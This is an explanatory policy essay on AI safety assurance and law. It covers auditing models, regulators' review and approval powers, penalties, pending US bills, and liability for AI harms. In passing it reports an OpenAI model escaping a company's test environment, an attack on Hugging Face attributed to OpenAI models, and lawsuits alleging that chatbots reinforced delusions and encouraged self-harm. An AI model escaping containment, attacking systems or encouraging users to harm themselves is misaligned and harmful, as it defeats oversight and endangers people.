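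*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. That authority has thousands of member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. An AI body might depend on three or four companies for most of its money and expertise, and would need a government agency with the power to reject its rules.

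A better system would have private firms do most audits, but a public body would assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that developers must support. The public body would run the classified tests itself and recheck a sample of the private work. If it repeated a fifth of the 50 person-years in the earlier example, it would need about ten specialists, which a government could realistically hire. Developers could reasonably object to an auditor that also worked for a rival, so the public body would have to let them challenge an assignment over a specific conflict of interest, but not just because they expected a harsh report.

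## How regulators check evidence and enforce the duties

An auditor can report that a developer broke its own safety rules, but cannot fine the developer or take a model off the market. Regulators and courts can do both, and the laws differ in how much evidence a regulator sees before it must decide whether to use those powers.

### Disclosure, review and approval

Under a disclosure regime, a company publishes its evidence and the state can hold it to what it published. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly work this way. Under a review regime, such as the EU's for general-purpose models, the company also submits its evidence to a regulator, but can release the model without waiting for an answer. Under an approval regime, the company has to wait for approval before release, as drug companies do with new medicines.

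| | Who has to prove what | What happens when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | The state must prove that the company broke a duty or misled people | The state can seek a fine, but the model stays available |
| **Review** | The company must justify its decision, and the regulator must establish a breach before it can fine | The regulator can demand the evidence and restrict the model, which stays available in the meantime |
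| **Approval** | The company must satisfy the regulator that the model meets the standard | The company cannot release the model |

In the hacking case, novices using the model solved 11 exercises and an automated agent solved 13. If the developer reported only the novices' result, California's attorney general would have to find out about the agent's result, perhaps from an employee, and then persuade a court that the omission broke the law. In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice must give the AI Office all relevant results, so the omission would itself break the Code. A licensing body could refuse to decide until it had the full results. Under all three regimes, someone would still have to notice that a result was missing.

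CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how political support for licensing powerful models faded and a consensus began to form around published safety frameworks. In 2026, the US government nevertheless started deciding which models could be released, and members of Congress proposed putting that power into law.

### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and it does so through the AI Office. It has four main powers:

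- **Requesting information (Article 91):** it can demand a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance.
- **Evaluating the model (Article 92):** it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an interface or to the source code.
- **Requiring measures (Article 93):** it can tell the developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.
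- **Fining (Article 101):** it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach.

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the documents and other information it has gathered are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can require extra safeguards against such a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". These requirements protect developers from orders based on a hunch, but a dangerous model could stay on the market for weeks while the AI Office gathers the evidence it needs.

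The Commission can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. Without these fines, a developer with an alarming test result might be better off hiding it than handing it over.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the AI Office has used these powers. The Act does not require it to announce a request for information, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer in private. A fine in the first four months would also have been unusually fast, because the Commission took two years to fine X under its rules for online platforms. A lack of public cases this early would therefore be weak evidence that developers are complying or that the AI Office is inactive.

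### What signing the Code of Practice does

Companies can use the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, but the Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". It therefore carries less weight than a harmonised standard.

The AI Office could find that a signatory failed in its legal duty to assess systemic risk even if the company followed the Code's procedures, for example if its hacking exercises turned out to be nothing like real attacks. A signatory that misses one of the Code's measures has not automatically broken the Act, but it would have to show that it met the duty in some other way.

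The main benefit of signing the Code is that a company knows what the AI Office will check. According to its 2025 guidelines, the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. Developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, have to explain their own measures, for example by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

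### Penalties in the states

Attorneys general enforce all three state laws. In California, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own safety framework. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's main civil penalty also applies only to large developers.

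These sums are small for the companies concerned. Suppose a developer would save $5 million by skipping a study it had promised in its framework, and has a 20% chance of being caught. With a single $1 million fine, the expected penalty would be $200,000. The fine would have to exceed $25 million to outweigh the saving. Under the EU's rules, a developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million, so even a 2% chance of the maximum would mean an expected penalty of €6 million, more than the developer would save. Bad publicity may deter a company more than a state fine, but only if the public hears about the breach.

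California forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. New York and Illinois have similar bans. California's ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

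The exception makes a company's internal records important. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help novices hack a power grid, and someone later proves this wrong using a better agent program. The exception should protect the developer if it had tested the model competently, but not if its own testers had already reported that the model could give this help. A developer that sincerely believed its claim but never tested it is the hard case. Good faith would not be enough, because the statement also had to be reasonable. A court would have to decide how much testing a reasonable developer would have done.

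Without the exception, companies might say as little as possible about risk, since any honest forecast could turn out to be false. But the exception also gives a company some reason to avoid tests that might contradict its public statements. Regulators can reduce that temptation by asking which tests the company considered and decided not to run.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

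The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate safety claims without a frontier AI law, because its founding act has banned deceptive business practices since 1938. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a developer that advertises a model as safe should already have evidence for that claim.

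In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law.

Unlike the state laws, the FTC's power has no compute or revenue threshold, so the agency can pursue a small developer or a company that merely uses someone else's model. The FTC might also give some force to the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. The accord has little legal force by itself, as the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates. But if a company advertised its promise to hire auditors and then broke it, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers.

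But this older law is a poor substitute for a safety regime. A company that makes no claims about bioweapons risk has not deceived anyone about it. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, but it must generally show that they cause or are likely to cause consumers substantial injury, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that has not happened. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can obtain an order that lasts for years and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such orders often require regular outside assessments, so an FTC case could create an audit duty for one company, although Congress has imposed none.

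### Approval without a licensing law

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the controls forced Anthropic to remove both models from public access. Ten days before the controls, the president had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing.

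Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic.

The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of explicit authority from Congress. Without public criteria, a developer cannot know what evidence would be enough, and nobody else can tell whether the government is treating companies equally. Members of both parties raised similar concerns and asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress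 Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). A government with these powers could also delay a model for political reasons and describe the delay as a safety decision.

### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

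| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| **Who can block a model** | The government; in the July version, the Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
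| **When** | In the July version, when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Before release | Before release if the model seems unacceptably dangerous; also by emergency order |
| **Safety standards** | No binding federal standards | Approval required for advanced models | Government-set standards that models must meet |

Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out how the Act's emergency orders would have worked. The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, so the Secretary could stop a model for up to 135 days before having to make a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the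 order. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

Like a disclosure regime, this puts the burden of proof on the government, but it gives the government a much stronger remedy than a fine. The weakness is that the developer holds most of the evidence. Only "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire an organisation to assess their risks continuously. That organisation would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. For a smaller developer, the Secretary would have to rely mainly on the company's reports and a yearly compliance audit.

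The July bill's ordinary penalties were also higher than the states'. They ran up to $1 million per violation per day, so a document 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million. In exchange, the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an earlier draft, which limited its override of state laws on AI development to three years. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

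MONITOR is the closest to a normal licensing system, because a developer would need approval to release an advanced model. SAFE is broader in one respect, since government evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. A licence for public release would come too late to stop a model from escaping a company's own test environment, as an OpenAI model did in July.

Maloy, SAFE's only Republican backer, wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before their AI is widely used, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That would put the burden of proof on developers. Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, routine testing might not begin until July 2028. The emergency powers would apply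 almost immediately.

Developers seem more willing to accept audits than a government veto. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

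### Can regulators do the checking?

The power to block models is of little use to a regulator that cannot evaluate them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release can be only as effective as the testing agency's staff and tools allow. It also suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

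The testing workload would be manageable but not small. If five developers each released six major models a year and each test took 30 days, a year's testing would take one team 900 days, so the agency would need three teams. Testing each model again before internal use would raise that to five. Each team would need specialists in several risks, and the agency would also have other work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists duties that include licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders.

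An overstretched regulator may delay safe models or approve dangerous ones without looking closely. A deadline limits the delay. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of how its proposals might work, government evaluators have 30 days to test a model, and the developer may go ahead if they find nothing. This is fair to developers, but a slow or understaffed regulator then approves models by default. The testing period should therefore start only when the developer has supplied the evidence and access the evaluators need.

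Ritual compliance is harder to prevent. A regulator with too few experts will tend to check whether a file is complete, and companies will learn to produce complete files. In the same scenario, government examiners work inside the company and might notice that a test that used to take six weeks now takes two. An official who sees only the final report would probably miss this. The evaluators also run tests the company has never seen, so it cannot prepare for them.

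Despite these problems, self-reporting is not a good alternative. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose, and called for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. The groups campaign for regulation, but the events of 2026 support them on this point. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, and Anthropic missed one incident in its first search for similar cases.

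For most models, review is probably the best use of a small regulator's time, if the regulator can test a model without the developer's consent and stop it quickly. Mistakes can then often be reversed, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model from its servers. Approval is easier to justify when a developer plans to publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, since no regulator can recall the copies. An approval rule would burden open-weight developers most, and they could fairly ask for published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

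## How assurance evidence affects liability

Fines for breaking the frontier laws go to the state, so anyone injured by an AI system has to sue for compensation. The injured person usually has little more than a medical record or a chat transcript, while the company holds the test results, logs and internal emails. In *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), NTIA expected audits and disclosures to help build the records needed for law enforcement. Those records can also help an injured person who sues.

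### What a court can use the evidence for

| Question for the court | Evidence that could help the injured person | Evidence that could help the company |
|---|---|---|
| **What did the company know?** | A test from before release that showed the failure | Competent tests that looked for the failure and did not find it |
| **What did reasonable care require?** | A precaution that rivals took, or that the company had promised | An audit showing that the company followed good practice |
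| **Was the product defective?** | A safer design that the company considered and rejected | Results showing that the safer design would have caused other harm |
| **What caused the harm?** | Logs that connect the system's output to the injury | Logs showing that a person overruled the system |

The same test report can help both sides in a lawsuit. In the hospital example, the triage system identified 96% of urgent patients under 80 but only 85% of older ones. If it missed an 84-year-old's heart attack, her lawyers could use the developer's test report to prove that the developer knew about the weakness. The developer could reply that it had put the 85% figure in the instructions for use, and that the hospital should have had a nurse check older patients. The hospital might then have to pay.

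General warnings are weaker evidence of knowledge than a specific test result. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California, seeking a court order rather than compensation. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". Such statements show that a company took the broad danger seriously, but not that it knew a particular model would, for example, give a particular user dangerous medical advice. If courts gave these statements much weight, executives would learn to stop warning the public.

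### Negligence and the $2 million test

To win a negligence claim, the injured person (the claimant) must generally prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. American judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company should take a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the reduction in the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

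B < P × L

Suppose a developer skips a $2 million test that would have cut the chance of a $500 million loss from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is:

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million

Skipping the test looks negligent because it would have saved more than it cost. The test would have been worth running if it reduced the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points.

The developer could dispute the cost. A test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result, so the $2 million has to include any repairs. If the test would also have delayed the release at a cost of $4 million, the total would be $6 million, more than the expected saving. The claimant might answer that the developer could have run the test while it finished other work.

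The reduction of one percentage point is harder to establish, particularly for a kind of disaster that has never happened. If experts' estimates range from 0.1 to 2 percentage points, the expected saving is anywhere from $500,000 to $10 million, a range too wide for the formula to settle the case. A court may then care more about whether other developers run the test, or whether the company promised it in its own framework. Common practice is not conclusive either way, since a whole industry can be careless.

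Even if the developer was negligent, the claimant must still prove causation, normally by showing that the test would more likely than not have prevented the loss. The chance of the loss was 3% without the test and would have been 2% with it. On these figures alone, the chance that the test would have prevented the loss that occurred is only one in three. If the test had instead cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.5%, that chance would be two in three, and the claimant could win.

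Specific evidence can overcome this problem. The claimant's experts could run the omitted test on the version of the model that caused the harm. If the test exposes the same failure, the court no longer has to rely on averages. They can do this only if the developer has kept that version.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive states that it is. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules continue to cover earlier ones. (A correction in May 2026 moved the date back by a day from 9 December, which closed a one-day gap between the two sets of rules.)

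Only people, not companies, can claim for their losses. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity.

The triage developer would be liable if its system was defective. The company that supplied the underlying model could also be liable if a defect in the model made the system defective, and the patient could claim the full amount from either. Terms of service cannot remove this liability. The developer's liability is also not reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

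A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a developer can improve its model without admitting fault.

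**Disclosure of evidence.** The patient first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. For example, a hospital record might show that she arrived with chest pain and that the system ranked her last. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as accuracy figures for older patients and complaints from other hospitals. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence consists of very long logs.

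The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court can presume some of these.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose | Defect | The developer refuses to hand over its accuracy figures |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The developer ignored a legal duty to make the system accurate |
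| The product obviously malfunctions in normal or foreseeable use | Defect | The system ranks every patient as non-urgent for an hour |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | The system often misses heart attacks, and the patient has one in the waiting room |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain the ranking, but the system ranked similar patients much higher |

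The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. If it lost the accuracy figures, for example, it might commission new tests on the same version.

The presumption about broken safety requirements will have limited use at first. The AI Act's duties for a triage system do not start until December 2027, and older systems are largely exempt. A patient injured by an older system may be able to rely on medical device law instead. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, so missing one of its measures does not trigger the presumption. A breach of the AI Act's duties on frontier models might trigger it, but a court would first have to decide whether those duties count as product safety requirements.

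A developer that obeys the safety rules can still lose a liability case. It has a defence if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, and another if nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". For the second defence, showing that the developer's own staff missed the problem is not enough. If researchers had published a way to get around the model's safeguards, the developer would struggle to argue that the weakness was undiscoverable. EU countries can remove this defence for some kinds of product.

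A software developer also remains responsible for what it controls after sale. It cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

Patients have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Long before any of these deadlines, the hospital may have deleted the triage log that would prove what happened.

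### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product rules mainly reach companies that make or import a system. If the hospital ignored the developer's warning about older patients, the patient would normally have to sue the hospital under national law and prove fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have made such claims easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions.

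The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. Poland, which chaired meetings of EU governments at the time, had wanted to keep working on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice to 6 October 2025.

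The attack on Hugging Face revived the argument over AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament that October in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes, and wanted the law to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

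Van Sparrentak has identified a gap. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so it may escape liability for a model that breaks out of a test. A company like Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway, because only individuals can. A fine from the Commission would not pay for the victim's repairs. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of Parliament are concerned that such tests leave people and European businesses without full protection.

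### Suing in the United States

The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly creates no private right of action, so a victim cannot sue a developer simply for violating it. But the act preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so the victim can still sue for negligence or over a defective product.

The breach may help with such a claim, because American courts sometimes treat breaking a safety law as proof of carelessness, or at least as evidence of it, if the law aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer would argue that the Illinois act exists to prevent catastrophes, so failing to publish a framework has no bearing on one user's injury. That argument would be weaker if the developer had skipped a promised hacking test and a criminal then used its model to shut down a hospital's computers.

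The main American cases so far concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, killed himself. The company argued that its app was software and therefore not subject to strict product liability. On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

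The ruling has limits. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) notes that the court treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect came from its design. A missing age check could be a design defect, but it is less clear that an opinion expressed by the chatbot could be one. The case also never reached a verdict on whether the app was defective. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle this and similar lawsuits, and that the court filings included no settlement terms or admission of liability.

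OpenAI faces many more cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated 12 of them in February 2026. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion covering eight of the cases, five of them over deaths. In four of the eight, the claimants also relied on the idea that breaking a law can establish negligence.

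Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by late July and that lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could take years. Four more people sued in October, and their lawyers expected those cases to join the coordinated group.

The claims in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and "negligent undertaking". Negligent undertaking generally applies when someone takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly. A claimant might argue that a developer took on that job by publishing a safety framework. If courts accepted this argument, frameworks would become more useful to victims, but companies would have another reason to keep them vague.

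OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. *Garcia* is an early ruling by one trial court, so other judges are free to agree with OpenAI.

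If such a case goes ahead, the court could rely on monitoring records to decide what OpenAI should have known. Evidence that an automatic filter flagged the gunman's messages would help the claimants, especially if an employee had read the alert. If the filter had checked the messages and flagged none of them, OpenAI could argue that it had taken a reasonable precaution, and the claimants would ask how well the filter worked in tests.

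Causation is difficult in these cases because a chatbot is seldom the only influence on someone in distress. For example, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A state lawsuit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal one concerns whether it contributed to his. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April to halt the federal case, partly because he doubted that the state case would settle every issue. A court might find from the same chat logs that ChatGPT contributed to one death but not the other.

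Eight state attorneys general also filed complaints against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also allege that it moved from one release to the next without enough testing, and Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. To defend itself, OpenAI may have to produce the test results behind its safety claims. Any results that become public could also help private claimants.

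### Can a court see an audit report?

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The Illinois exemption from public-records requests stops people from getting unredacted audit reports and working papers from the state, but a judge can still order the developer or the auditor to produce them. The developer can ask the judge to limit who may read them, for instance to the other side's lawyers and experts.

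The developer might also claim legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. Privilege would be hard to claim for the yearly Illinois audit, because the law requires the audit and the developer must publish a redacted copy. It could be easier to claim for a voluntary review that the developer's lawyers commissioned to help them give legal advice. A developer therefore has a reason to send its most thorough reviews through its lawyers, which could keep victims and regulators from ever seeing them.

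An audit report may also prove less than either side hopes. Suppose a report finds that a developer "substantially complied" with its framework but skipped one outside test for bioweapons risk. The skipped test would do little to support a claim by someone whom the developer's chatbot encouraged to stop taking medication. If the framework never mentioned vulnerable users, the finding of substantial compliance would not help the developer's defence much either.

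### Why fear of litigation can discourage testing

Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot reinforces delusions in very long conversations, and it could spend $1 million on a study to find out. If the study confirms the problem and the developer does not fix it promptly, the report may become the most damaging document in a later trial. It could also support punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. If the developer never runs the study, a claimant has to prove what the study would have found.

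Negligence law partly corrects this incentive because a company is also responsible for dangers it should have known about. Skipping an obvious and affordable study, such as the $2 million test, can itself be careless. But the claimant must first identify the missing study, and she may not know that anyone suggested it.

The EU's disclosure rule has a similar weakness. A court can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence it has, but this presumption doesn't cover tests the company never ran. The claimant would instead have to rely on the presumption for technically complex cases, which requires her to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

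It is hard to know how often companies avoid tests for this reason, because a decision not to test may leave no record. The simplest remedy is to make important tests mandatory. Courts can also protect companies that fix problems. US federal courts generally do not let claimants use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a product defect. This makes companies less afraid to act on what they learn, but the protection usually does not cover the investigation that found the problem.

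Aviation offers another model. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but lets claimants use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI could protect an internal team's frank discussion of what went wrong while leaving the logs and test results available to victims. Protecting the test results would go too far, because the company is often their only source.

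### Should an audit protect a company from lawsuits?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. California's SB 813, as first proposed, would have strengthened a developer's defence against claims for injury or property damage if a recognised auditor had certified its model. The final act drops this protection.

Supporters of safe harbours expect companies to pay for audits if they get legal protection in return. A company that knows it will be protected may also show an auditor its worst results instead of hiding them. A developer can plan around a published standard, whereas a jury decides what reasonable care required only after someone has been hurt. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), makes a related argument against strict liability.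 He thinks courts know too little about AI's wider effects and could discourage systems that do far more good than harm.

A safe harbour protects developers at victims' expense. Suppose a certified model injures 100 people, each of whom loses $1 million. If 60 of them could win without a safe harbour and only 20 with one, the safe harbour shifts $40 million of losses from the developer to victims. McGinnis's argument does not fully overcome this objection, because a system that benefits millions of customers should usually earn enough to compensate the few it injures.

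A safe harbour also gives developers a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. If a developer expects to pay $30 million a year in damages and a certificate would halve that, the certificate is worth $15 million a year to the company even if its model is no safer. Pollution auditors in Gujarat understated emissions when the plants paid them, even though the plants had no comparable financial incentive.

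A certificate also should not protect a developer from liability for a product that has changed since it was certified. If an auditor approves a chatbot in January and the developer adds a memory feature in March that makes users more dependent on the chatbot, someone harmed in April should not lose a claim because of tests on the earlier version.

A narrower safe harbour could keep some of the benefits by protecting a company from punitive damages but leaving it liable for the victim's actual losses. The protection would apply only to the risks the auditor had tested, and would lapse if the company changed the model significantly or withheld evidence from the auditor. A regulator would have to assign the auditors. Companies would have less incentive to get an audit, but victims could still recover their losses if an auditor made a mistake.

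### What insurers could require

A liability insurer pays some of the damages a company owes, so it has its own reason to ask for evidence. Before covering the triage developer, it could require an outside security test, accuracy figures for each age group, and a promise to keep logs for ten years. It could charge a higher premium if the model's supplier can change the model without notice, or refuse to cover hospitals where no nurse checks the rankings. If the developer lied in its application, the insurer might be able to cancel the policy.

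If an insurer covered the whole $500 million loss, the $2 million test would reduce its expected payments from $15 million to $10 million. The insurer could then offer a $3 million discount for running the test, and both sides would be better off.

The calculation changes if the policy pays at most $100 million. The test would then save the insurer only $1 million on average, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on a $2 million test, even though the test would still save $5 million overall. A small, uninsured developer with only $50 million in assets has the same problem. It cannot lose more than that in court, so the test is worth at most $500,000 to the developer's owners.

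Insurers also lack the claims history to price AI risk well. They can use decades of claims to estimate how many houses will burn down next year, but few claims involving frontier AI have been settled. Many AI losses may also happen at once. One faulty update to a popular model could cause accidents at thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas fires in different cities are mostly unrelated.

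The largest risks may be uninsurable. The California complaint quotes a November 2026 share-offering document in which Anthropic warned about the scale of harm from a catastrophic AI incident. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, the document says the entire insurance industry may not be able to cover that harm. The US government requires nuclear reactor operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than their insurance covers. A similar pool for frontier developers would give each company a reason to care whether its rivals test properly, but it could not cover an unlimited loss.

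By December 2030, the European Commission must report on how the EU Product Liability Directive is working, including whether companies can get product liability insurance. Meanwhile, insurers may learn a good deal about which safety measures reduce claims. They normally keep such data private because it helps them compete, so a regulator that wanted to use it would probably have to require them to share it.
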